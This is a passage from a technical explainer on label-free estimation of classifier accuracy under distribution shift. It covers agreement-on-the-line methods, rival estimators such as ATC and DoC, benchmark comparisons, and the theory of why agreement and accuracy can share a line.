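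When the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models by ID accuracy, so it can't improve on choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy. But it also estimates each model's accuracy on the new data. The developer learns that model 1 is probably right about 84% of the time on that data and can decide whether that is good enough. ALine-D can reverse the order of two models with similar ID accuracy.

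Kim and colleagues tested using ID accuracy to choose settings for test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabeled test inputs while it is in use. Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer cannot tune directly without OOD labels. The main test used TENT, which updates a network's normalization layers to make its predictions more certain. Kim and colleagues varied one setting at a time, picked the adapted network with the best ID accuracy, and compared its OOD accuracy with the highest OOD accuracy in that group.

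On Camelyon17, the network chosen by ID accuracy was within 1.4 points of the best one for each of the four settings Kim and colleagues varied. IM, a competing method of choosing without labels, was about 46 points off for two of the four. On ImageNet-C, IM did better. It was within 1.5 points of the best network for both learning rate and batch size, while selection by ID accuracy was 9.7 points off for learning rate and 5.6 for batch size. Kim and colleagues traced the learning-rate failure to networks adapted with very small learning rates, which did not lie on the same line as the others.

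Choosing by ID accuracy also requires the candidates to share one line. The lines for different adaptation methods have different slopes and intercepts, so the method with the best ID accuracy may not be the best on the OOD data. The estimates can help choose between methods in this case. For five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, Kim and colleagues fitted a separate agreement line for each method and estimated the OOD accuracy of its chosen network. Ranking the methods by these estimates gave the same order as ranking by true accuracy.

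### Sampling error

Every rate in the calculation is estimated from a finite sample. If the images are independent and the true rate is p, the rate measured on m images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For an agreement of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points on the 2,000 images of one version of CIFAR-10.1 and 0.3 points on the 22,108 satellite images of fMoW, both of which are test sets in *ODP-Bench*. It is 3 points on the benchmark's smallest OOD set, which has 180 face photographs from CelebA.

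Near 100%, where the probit scale stretches small differences, the error grows in probits even as it shrinks in percentage points. For 2,000 images:

| True rate | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in probits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.047 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.083 |
| 99.9% | 0.07 | 0.21 |

At 99.9% agreement, two models differ on about two images in 2,000, and a third disagreement lowers the probit from 3.09 to 2.97. The line fit weights every pair equally, so a noisy pair near 100% influences the slope as much as a well-measured pair at 80%. If two models agree on every image in the sample, the probit is infinite and the line can't be fitted, so the developer has to leave the pair out or use a larger sample.

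Noise in the in-distribution agreements, which are on the x-axis, tends to flatten the fitted line. A line that is too flat underestimates the out-of-distribution accuracy of the best models in the set and overestimates that of the worst.

Suppose the developer in the example had 2,000 OOD images and, by chance, measured an agreement of 74% instead of 73% for models 2 and 3, a difference of about one standard error. The slope would fall from 0.770 to 0.699, but the accuracy estimates would change much less because the intercept would rise. ALine-S would give 83.9%, 79.4% and 74.6%, and ALine-D would give 83.1%, 80.7% and 74.2%.

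The ALine-D estimate for model 1 has dropped by almost a point, although only the agreement between models 2 and 3 was changed. Their higher agreement raises their own estimates, so the estimate for model 1 must fall to satisfy the two equations that include it. With only three models, the system has as many equations as unknowns, so there are no extra equations to average out such an error.

Adding models only partly makes up for having few images. All pairs are evaluated on the same images, so an OOD sample that happens to be harder than the OOD data in general lowers all the agreements. On the ID side, some of this error cancels because an unusually easy sample raises both the accuracies and the agreements, and the estimators depend largely on the difference between the two. A developer should therefore measure ID accuracy and ID agreement on the same images.

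The estimate can work with little ID data. Kim and colleagues repeated their estimates using 50% down to 1% of the ID data, drawing ten random subsets at each size. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C (a similar set of corrupted images in 100 classes), 5% of the data gave estimation errors close to those with 50%. On ImageNet-C, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, even 1% gave a smaller error than the other label-free methods they compared.

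A 5% subset of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has 500 images, which gives a 95% accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point. A developer with only one subset could therefore still get an unrepresentative one. The experiment reduced only the ID data, so it does not show how few OOD images would be enough.

Neither estimator works without ID data, which some developers don't have. For example, a hospital may receive a finished model but not the original patients' images, because privacy rules prevent sharing them. Kim and colleagues list this dependence on ID data as a limitation and leave removing it to future research.

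### Computing cost

Running the models takes far more computation than the estimation. Each model has to process the ID validation data and the OOD data once, and the developer stores its predictions. The 269 Camelyon17 networks make about 32 million predictions on the 33,560 ID and 85,054 OOD patches. Comparing the stored classes for all 36,046 pairs then takes about 4.3 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Test-time adaptation requires more computation because the network changes with every batch of test inputs, so Kim and colleagues also ran a batch of ID data through the updated network at each step.

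Most of the computation goes into training the models, if the developer doesn't already have them. A developer who has just one network can look for others trained on the same task. Baek and colleagues estimated the OOD accuracy of one newly trained CIFAR-10 network by combining it with 29 existing networks. They also found that checkpoints from a single training run can serve as the model set, with somewhat larger errors than independent networks. Saving checkpoints adds almost no computation, since the developer trains the network anyway.

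Some other methods that rely on several models require more computation because they train a special reference ensemble to judge the model of interest. ALine works with models from ordinary training or fine-tuning, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* notes that many fine-tuned models are already available for download. *ODP-Bench* provides 1,444 trained models across its datasets, so anyone comparing estimators can skip the training. A hospital with its own staining and scanner will rarely find models for its task in such a collection, and would have to train at least two more networks or save checkpoints during training.

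## How accurate the estimates are against other label-free methods

ALine needs at least three networks trained for the same task, while most other label-free methods need only the network being evaluated, along with labeled ID data and unlabeled OOD data. ALine therefore has to be clearly more accurate to justify the extra networks. In the 2022 comparison by Baek and colleagues, it had the lowest error on seven of ten shifts, but its lead over the best other method was small on most shifts with a strong accuracy line. Larger benchmarks have since tested many newer methods, but most of these benchmarks left out ALine.

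### The rival estimators

Most of the other methods start from a network's confidence. For each input x, the network computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. That highest probability is its confidence, written conf(x) below.

*Average confidence* (AC) uses the mean confidence on the OOD data as the estimate:

AC = E_OOD[conf(x)]

The average confidence (AC) estimate is correct if the network is well calibrated on the OOD data, so that its 80%-confident answers are right 80% of the time. Networks often become overconfident under a distribution shift, which makes AC too high.

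*Difference of confidences* (DoC) starts from the measured ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

DoC = Acc_ID − (E_ID[conf(x)] − E_OOD[conf(x)])

If a network is equally overconfident on both datasets, the estimate is unaffected because the excess cancels. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula. Baek and colleagues print it with the sign of the confidence drop reversed, which is probably a misprint, since it would raise the estimate when confidence falls. They tested this simple version because a stronger one needs information from several OOD datasets.

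*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) counts the inputs on which the network is confident enough. The developer first chooses a threshold t on the labeled ID data, so that the share of inputs above it equals the ID accuracy:

share of ID inputs with s(x) > t = Acc_ID

ATC = share of OOD inputs with s(x) > t

The score s(x) can be the confidence, but Baek and colleagues used the negative entropy, Σ p log p over the class probabilities. This is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and lowest when it spreads the probability evenly.

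Plain agreement estimates the average accuracy of two networks as their OOD agreement, Agr_OOD(h, h′), without using confidence. It lacks ALine's correction for the gap between agreement and accuracy, so it works only where the two are equal.

ProjNorm (projection norm) involves more training. The developer labels the OOD data with the network's own predictions, trains a reference network on those labels and measures the distance between the two networks. The distance tends to grow as accuracy falls, but it is not an estimate of accuracy.

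Model 1 from the earlier example has 95% ID accuracy. If its average confidence is 97% on the ID data and 91% on the OOD data, AC gives 91% and DoC gives 95 − (97 − 91) = 89%. ATC uses the confidence threshold that 95% of the ID images exceed, so if 87% of the OOD images exceed it, ATC gives 87%. Models 1 and 2 agree on 81% of the OOD images, so plain agreement gives 81% for the pair. ALine-S gave 84.3% for model 1. The confidence figures are invented, so this example shows only how the calculations differ.

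### Errors on ten shifts

For each method, Baek and colleagues computed the mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true OOD accuracy over all the networks in a set. The first eight shifts in the table have strong accuracy lines, but Camelyon17 and iWildCam do not.

| Shift | Plain agreement | AC | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
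| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 6.70 | – | 11.50 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 2.57 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 4.14 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| fMoW | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
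| RxRx1 | 8.69 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 7.35 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

The dash replaces a printed value of 66.2 for average confidence on ImageNetV2, which is so far from the other entries that it may be a misprint.

ALine-D clearly beats AC, DoC and plain agreement on most of these shifts, but its margin over ATC is mostly small. Over the eight shifts with strong lines, the average error is 1.48 points for ALine-D and 1.87 for ATC. Without RxRx1, the averages are 1.65 for ALine-D, 1.72 for ATC and 1.87 for ALine-S. On ImageNetV2, ATC's error is a little over half of ALine-D's.

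Baek and colleagues say ALine's error is at most 2% on shifts where agreement is on the line. This is roughly true for seven of the eight shifts, but the error on CIFAR-10.2 is 3.93%. The agreement line there is too high, and neither version of ALine can correct for that. The two-point error on ImageNetV2 likewise matches the gap between its accuracy and agreement lines.

Comparing ALine-D with plain agreement shows how much the linear fit improves the estimates. On RxRx1, using agreement itself as the accuracy estimate gives an error of 8.69 points, and ALine-D reduces it to 0.27. On Camelyon17, ALine-D reduces the error only from 6.79 to 5.47, because ID and OOD agreement are only weakly related there.

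ALine-D's errors are around 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the two shifts with weak lines. On Camelyon17, its error is less than half of ATC's 11.93, a result that Baek and colleagues find surprising and think still needs explaining. On iWildCam, average confidence (AC) has the lowest error, 4.46, and DoC is practically level with ALine-D. The comparison gives ATC, AC and DoC a small advantage, because Baek and colleagues ran each with and without temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs on ID data to improve calibration, and reported the lower error. Choosing the better version this way requires OOD labels, which a developer using these methods would not have.

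ALine-D had a mean error of 0.028 in F1, or 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, on the question-answering models described earlier.

ProjNorm does not output an accuracy estimate, so Baek and colleagues compared it with ALine-D by how well each method's output correlated with true accuracy. They tested both methods on one network, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, across every corruption type and severity level of CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation was 0.995 for ALine-D and 0.98 for ProjNorm, and the R² values were 0.974 and 0.973, so the two methods are effectively tied on this test. ALine-D used 29 other networks, while ProjNorm requires training a reference network for the OOD data.

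### Why ATC errs on weak networks

ATC's errors are concentrated in networks with low OOD accuracy, while ALine-D's estimates are about as good for poor networks as for good ones. Baek and colleagues point out that ATC estimates each network's accuracy from that network alone, whereas ALine combines information from the whole set. They do not explain why a single network's confidence would predict accuracy less well when the network is weak, but a possible reason lies in ATC's formula.

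Counting every input above a threshold t as a right answer includes some wrong answers and misses any right answers below t. The developer chooses t so that these two groups are equally large on the ID data and cancel, but this doesn't guarantee that they are equally large on the OOD data.

Suppose a network is right on 95% of ID images, and that wrong answers above ATC's threshold and right answers below it each make up 2% of all ID images. Then 40% of the network's wrong answers lie above the threshold, and about 2% of its right answers lie below it. If those shares stayed the same under a shift, ATC would overestimate accuracy by 0.42 points for every point of accuracy lost. It would estimate 88.6% for a network whose accuracy fell to 84%, and 74.7% for one whose accuracy fell to 60%, an error of almost 15 points.

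Real shifts usually lower confidence as well as accuracy, which moves some wrong answers below ATC's threshold and reduces the error in its estimate. ATC is accurate when this effect roughly cancels the error, as on ImageNetV2. The more accuracy a network loses, the larger the effect has to be, and whether it was large enough can't be determined from the network's outputs.

ALine's advantage matters less to a developer who has one good network than the table suggests, because the errors are averages over whole collections of networks, including many poor ones that nobody would deploy. For the best network in a collection, ATC may well be as accurate as ALine, and it doesn't require any other networks.

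### Rankings in a larger benchmark

Ten shifts are a small sample, and half of them are variants of CIFAR-10. *ODP-Bench* tests ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets, including medical images, satellite photographs, drawings, product reviews and online comments. It uses between 30 and 120 trained networks per dataset. It leaves out methods that need additional training, such as ProjNorm.

The measure is Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores and the networks' true OOD accuracies:

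ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's rank by score and its rank by accuracy. Several earlier studies had compared only networks of the same design, where most methods reach correlations above 0.95. *ODP-Bench* mixes designs, which is harder and closer to the choice a developer faces.

The next table shows the average of each method's published correlations and the number of datasets on which the method exceeds 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method. COTT, a variant of confidence optimal transport, measures how much the predicted probabilities on the OOD data would have to change to match the label distribution of the ID data. Neighborhood invariance is the share of slightly altered copies of an image that get the same prediction. The nuclear norm, explained below, is computed from all the predicted probabilities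 at once.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 7 of 29 |
| DoC | 0.26 | 5 of 29 |

Agreement and ATC are the strongest methods overall, and neither is clearly ahead. Agreement ranks first or ties for first on 12 datasets, including ImageNetV2 (0.996), both text datasets, and ObjectNet (0.973), which has photographs of objects from unusual angles. It fails badly on a few others. On Camelyon17 its correlation is −0.637, so networks with higher agreement scores tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. Its correlation is −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where the OOD data is the patient group with the worst results.

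ATC's correlations on these two datasets are weakly positive (0.296) and close to zero (0.052), so it doesn't identify the best network either, but it is less likely to select a bad one. Confidence optimal transport (0.796) and a measure of how well a network's features separate the classes (0.747) have the highest correlations on Camelyon17.

The accuracy of the estimates also depended on how the networks were pretrained. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, agreement worked best for networks pretrained on labeled images. ATC, COTT and neighborhood invariance improved when the starting weights came from CLIP or another method that does not train on class labels.

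It is unclear whether *ODP-Bench* tested ALine or plain agreement. Its agreement entry cites Baek and colleagues' work on agreement on the line, but its discussion of results explains the method by saying that agreement equals accuracy, which is the assumption behind plain agreement.

A rank correlation does not test how close the accuracy estimates are to the true values. On RxRx1, agreement ordered the networks almost perfectly in *ODP-Bench*, while plain agreement had an error of 8.69 points in the comparison by Baek and colleagues. The two sets of networks differ, but the results suggest that a method can rank networks well and still estimate their accuracy badly. Fitting a line is meant to correct the estimates, but *ODP-Bench* does not measure how well it does so.

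### Using more of one network's output

Several newer methods try to extract more information from a single network. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, work with logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The conversion discards information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places a number of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the labeled ID data. Each anchor has a position a, a peak value p and a parameter v that sets how quickly its influence fades. The probability that the network is right on an input with logits z is

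P(right) = sigmoid(Σ p · exp(−v² · dist(z, a)²))

where the sum runs over all anchors, the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and dist is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The developer fits the anchors on the ID data, where it is known which answers are right, and averages the probabilities over the OOD data. Inputs far from every anchor get the probability of a random guess.

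ALSA's errors were close to ATC's on two familiar shifts, 1.22 against 1.27 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 4.19 against 4.59 on CIFAR-10.2. ATC was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 2.28 points against ALSA's 4.18. The largest differences were on less familiar data. On Office-31, which contains pictures of office objects from three sources, ATC was off by 41.55 points and ALSA by 7.77. On a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, with later papers as the OOD data, ATC was off by 25.31 points and ALSA by 1.30, averaged over four network designs.

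Liu and colleagues compared ALSA with AC, DoC, ATC and other confidence methods, but not with any agreement method, and they mention agreement on the line only as related work. Their study and "Agreement on the line" both tested ATC, so ALSA and ALine-D can be compared indirectly. ATC's errors on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are similar in the two studies, and ALSA and ALine-D do about equally well relative to ATC on both datasets. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of networks.

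Deng and colleagues combine confidence with dispersity, which describes how evenly a network's predictions spread over the classes. A network can be confident and still bad if a shift causes it to assign almost everything to one class. To capture both properties in one number, they arrange the predicted probabilities in a matrix P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. They then compute the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and scale it:

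score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

With ten classes and more images than classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain about every image and assigns the same number of images to each class. The score is about 0.32 if the network is certain that every image belongs to the same class, even though the average confidence is 100% in both cases.

Deng and colleagues tested twelve label-free scores, none of which uses agreement, on two tasks. In the first, they followed a fixed network across many test sets, and the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with true accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC. In the second, they ranked many networks on a single OOD dataset. ATC and the nuclear norm had similar mean rank correlations on variants of ImageNet (0.942 and 0.935), but on Camelyon17 the correlation was only 0.111 for ATC, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

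The nuclear norm also has to be converted into an accuracy. A developer can fit a line between the score and accuracy on artificially corrupted copies of labeled ID images, then use the line to estimate accuracy on the new data. The score became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one, and data from a camera trap or a tumor screening program may well be more unbalanced than that.

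On ImageNetV2, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.939 in Deng and colleagues' benchmark but 0.260 in *ODP-Bench*, while ATC had 0.994 and 0.993. Deng and colleagues used 180 networks from the timm library and 90 vision-language models, and *ODP-Bench* used 109 networks from the Torchvision library. The method and the dataset were the same, so the choice of networks is a likely cause of the difference. An advantage measured on one collection of networks is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on another.

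### Borrowing a foundation model

Agreement methods need other networks trained on the same task, and these can share the same errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, instead use a foundation model as a second opinion. Their method, FRAP, works in three steps:

1. It compares each image with the name of every class in CLIP or the similar network SigLIP, and rescales the resulting probabilities until their distribution is as close as possible to that of the developer's own network.
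2. It averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to whichever network is more confident.
3. It scores each image by how well the developer's network matches this average, and counts the images above a threshold chosen on labeled ID data, much as ATC does.

Across 18 test sets, with networks saved at different stages of training, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP. The best rival, COTT, had 6.72, so FRAP beat it only when using CLIP. FRAP had the lowest error on 6 of the 18 test sets. Li and colleagues also compared FRAP with plain agreement and ProjNorm, but not with ALine. Their averages cannot be compared with those of Baek and colleagues because the networks and shifts differ.

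FRAP requires a foundation model that can recognize the classes by name. This is reasonable for photographs of animals or vehicles, but less so for RxRx1, where the classes are genetic treatments that few web captions would describe.

Researchers from the original group tested ALine again on networks after test-time adaptation and on fine-tuned foundation models, but these settings differ from those in the newer benchmarks. None of the studies above reports a direct comparison of ALine-D with ALSA, the nuclear norm or FRAP.

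### Choosing an encoder for blood cells

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) took 15 encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left them unchanged. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on images from one source to sort white blood cells into five types, then tested it on three other datasets with different microscopes and preparation methods.

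Every encoder had a macro F1 between 0.98 and 0.997 on in-distribution (ID) data, but performance dropped by between 34% and 72% on the other datasets. On the dataset with the largest shift, the rank correlation between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance was only 0.27, and the encoder that did best on ID data ranked tenth. With ID scores this close together, small differences between them are a poor guide to which encoder will do best elsewhere.

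Confidence was also misleading on the other data, where the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.35, compared with 0.004 on the ID data. AC uses average confidence as its accuracy estimate, so it would have greatly overestimated these classifiers' accuracy.

Sharma and Tapadiva also tried choosing the encoder without labels, by the entropy of its average prediction, which is high when the predictions spread evenly over the cell types. This worked almost as well as choosing with labels when the test set contained equal numbers of each type. Real blood samples consist mostly of neutrophils, one of the five types. When the test set had similarly skewed proportions, the chosen encoder scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best available one, which made the choice useless. They also list agreement on the line as a comparison but report no figures for it in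 the main text, so it remains unclear whether agreement would choose better when the classes are skewed.

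## Why agreement and accuracy can share a line

Nobody has yet proved that the agreement of deep networks must follow their accuracy line. The existing theory covers simpler models, mostly linear ones with Gaussian data. For these models, a short calculation gives the accuracy line. Agreement follows the same line only if the models' errors overlap by the right amount, and most of the theory concerns when this happens.

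### The accuracy line for linear classifiers

Suppose two classes, such as tumor and no tumor, are equally common and labeled y = 1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

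The prediction is right whenever yθᵀx, the classifier's score, is positive. The score has mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ, so

Acc(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

The probit of accuracy is therefore the mean of the score divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a distribution shift multiplies the class means by α and the covariance by γ². The mean of every score then changes by the factor α and its standard deviation by the factor γ, which gives

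Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID)

The slope does not depend on the weights θ, so all linear classifiers lie on one line, regardless of training. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 80% has 72.2%. The shift multiplies the probit of accuracy by a constant, which is a reason to plot accuracies in probits.

Miller and colleagues proved a more general version for inputs whose numbers are uncorrelated and share one standard deviation σ. In their version the class mean also moves by a distance β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier then deviates from the line by at most

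(β / γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

in probits. The deviation is small because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the extra movement hardly changes the score. With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and a probability of 95%, the bound is 0.14 for 100 dimensions and 0.004 for 100,000. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, logistic and ridge regression fell on the predicted line. So did nearest neighbors, which is not a linear method and which the proof does not cover.

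The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who chose the direction after inspecting the classifiers could scatter them widely around the line. Pretraining can also break this condition, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. Pretrained models may then lie above the line, which would fit the iWildCam results, where networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a separate line.

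The covariance also has to change by a single factor. For example, a classifier that uses one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is right 84.1% of the time, and so is a classifier that uses a different feature with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, because both have a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of 1. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature lowers the ratios to 0.71 and 0.10, and the accuracies to 76.0% and 54.0%. If the noise on each feature instead had the same standard deviation as the feature itself, both accuracies would fall to 76.0% and the classifiers would stay on one line.

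The Gaussian model is crude, but it predicted which kind of noise would weaken the linear fit in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. The accuracy line had an R² of 0.93 with noise that matched the covariance of the images, and 0.44 with independent noise.

It is less accurate about the line's position. Its intercept is zero, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy also has 50% OOD accuracy. The six strong accuracy lines that Baek and colleagues fitted have intercepts between −0.16 and −0.31. Those lines come from tasks with ten or more classes, where 50% accuracy has no special meaning.

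### Why agreement does not follow automatically

Two linear classifiers agree when their scores have the same sign. How often that happens depends on their two accuracies and on the correlation between their scores for inputs of a given class:

r = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

A shift that multiplies Σ by γ² leaves r unchanged, because the factor cancels.

The numbers in the rest of this subsection are worked examples, not measurements from any study. Take two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy, or 1 in probits, and a shift with a slope of 0.5. Their OOD accuracy is 69.1%. If r is 0, their errors are independent given the label. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracy p

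Agr = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 73.3% on the ID data and 57.3% on the OOD data. In probits, agreement falls from 0.622 to 0.185, about 0.30 times its ID value, whereas accuracy falls to 0.5 times its ID value. If agreement had followed the accuracy line, it would have been 62.2% on the OOD data. Agreement is therefore about five points below the line, even though accuracy follows the line exactly here.

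Other correlations give other ratios for the same two classifiers and the same shift:

| Correlation r | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD probit ÷ ID probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 75.9% | 62.4% | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.58 |
| 0.66 | 84.1% | 76.3% | 0.72 |

A correlation of about 0.27 would give a ratio of 0.5. With a higher correlation, agreement falls less than accuracy does, because the classifiers still make the same mistakes as each other when their accuracy drops.

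An older explanation of the accuracy line also fails to explain why agreement follows it. As Baek and colleagues describe it, Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra assumed that a less accurate model is rarely right on an input that a more accurate model gets wrong. In the extreme case, the better model's errors are a subset of the worse model's. If two wrong models also always give the same wrong answer, the two disagree only on the inputs that the better model alone gets right. On CIFAR-10, networks with 95% and 90% accuracy would then agree on 95% of the images. On CIFAR-10.1, where the accuracy line puts them at 87.9% and 80.6%, they would agree on 92.7%. The accuracy line maps 95% on CIFAR-10 to 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1, so the pair's agreement would lie almost five points above the line.

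Agreement would be too low for the two lines to coincide if networks' errors were independent, and too high if their errors were nested. Real networks lie somewhere in between, and a theory of agreement on the line has to explain why their errors overlap by roughly the right amount.

### The disagreement equality

Agreement and accuracy would share a line if they were equal on both datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, gave a condition for this equality, which they call the generalization disagreement equality. The result concerns networks trained by the same procedure that differ only in its randomness, such as the starting weights.

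Imagine training very many such networks and letting them vote on an input x. Write v_k(x) for the share that votes for class k. A network drawn at random is right with probability v_y(x), where y is the correct class. Two networks drawn at random agree with probability Σ v_k(x)², summed over the classes. Averaged over the data,

expected accuracy = E[v_y(x)]

expected agreement = E[Σ v_k(x)²]

The condition is *class-aggregated calibration*. Among all pairs of an input and a class where a share q of the networks vote for the class, the class must be correct in a fraction q of the pairs, for every q between 0 and 1. Each pair then adds q² to the expected accuracy, because the class gets a share q of the votes and is correct with probability q. Each pair also adds q² to the expected agreement, so the two are equal.

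Suppose that, on each image in a set, 80% of the networks vote for "cat" and 20% for "dog". If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these images show cats and the rest show dogs. A random network is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and two random networks agree with the same probability, 0.8² + 0.2². Under a distribution shift, perhaps only 60% of the images with such votes show cats. Accuracy on them falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, but agreement is still 68% because the votes haven't changed.

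Jiang and colleagues first proved the equality under a stricter condition, class-wise calibration, which must hold for each class separately. The weaker condition lets errors in different classes cancel, for instance if the votes overstate how likely cats are and understate how likely dogs are. They also defined a class-aggregated calibration error, which measures how far an ensemble is from meeting the weaker condition. The expected calibration error common in machine learning considers only the class with the highest probability.

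Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplified the proofs and questioned how useful the result is. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as its members disagree more. The calibration condition can therefore fail when disagreement is high, which is when a developer cares most about the estimate. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the developer could use to measure accuracy directly.

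The equality does not cover all the pairs on the agreement line either. Suppose networks of one design have vote shares a_k(x) and networks of another design have vote shares b_k(x), and both ensembles satisfy the calibration condition. A random network of one design agrees with a random network of the other with probability E[Σ a_k(x) b_k(x)]. The same algebra as before then gives

average accuracy − agreement = ½ E[Σ (a_k(x) − b_k(x))²]

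The right side is never negative, and it is zero only if the two designs vote alike on almost every input. If their vote shares differed by 0.3 on every image in a two-class task, agreement would be 9 percentage points below average accuracy. Calibration therefore does not make agreement equal accuracy for mixed pairs. It also does not guarantee equality for two checkpoints of one training run, because they are not independent draws from the same procedure. Baek and colleagues still found both kinds of pair on the agreement line, and they concluded that the conditions of Jiang and colleagues are not enough to explain the line.

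What a shared line requires is weaker than equality. As with the CIFAR-10 pairs described earlier, a pair's gap between average accuracy and agreement, in probits, only has to change in proportion to the slope:

gap on OOD data = slope × gap on ID data

If agreement and accuracy share a line, a pair of classifiers whose agreement equals its accuracy on ID data would also have equal agreement and accuracy on OOD data. Baek and colleagues suggest that this may reveal something about calibration under such shifts. But the equality follows from the shared line, so it can't explain why the line is shared. It fails for the classifiers with a correlation of 0.66 in the table above, whose agreement equals their accuracy on ID data but is seven points higher than their accuracy on OOD data.

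In *ODP-Bench*, agreement ranked networks better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, even though calibration was worse on RxRx1. Agreement can still rank networks well when it differs from accuracy, as long as the gap changes regularly from pair to pair. In the 2022 comparison, ALine-D was also far more accurate than plain agreement on RxRx1, as one would expect if agreement did not equal accuracy there but the two still shared a line. The two studies used different networks, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

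Calibration may still affect how well plain agreement works. On PACS, agreement worked best for networks pretrained on labeled images. *ODP-Bench* suggests this is because the disagreement equality holds better for these networks, but it did not test this explanation.

### Random features regression

Disagreement between models that predict numbers instead of classes has a simple link to their errors. For two predictors f₁ and f₂, let D be the average squared difference between their predictions, and let MSE be the average squared error. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, build on the identity

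D(f₁, f₂) = 2 × [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(average of f₁ and f₂)]

Disagreement thus measures how much error averaging the two predictors removes. An error that both make stays in the average and adds nothing to D. Eaton and colleagues use the identity to show that independently trained models can agree closely without being accurate. They do not study distribution shift, but the identity also applies there. If two predictors have the same mean squared error (MSE), and c is the correlation between their errors, computed without subtracting their means, then D = 2 × MSE × (1 − c). Disagreement and error therefore grow by the same factor under a shift only if c stays the same.

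*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* studies random features regression, where the model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights. Ridge regression fits the output layer by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and the shift changes their covariance. In the training data, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The number of training examples, the number of inputs per example and the width of the hidden layer all grow in fixed proportions. In this setting, the paper examines whether disagreement on the shifted data is a linear function of disagreement on the original data as the width varies.

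Two such models can differ in their random weights, their training data or both:

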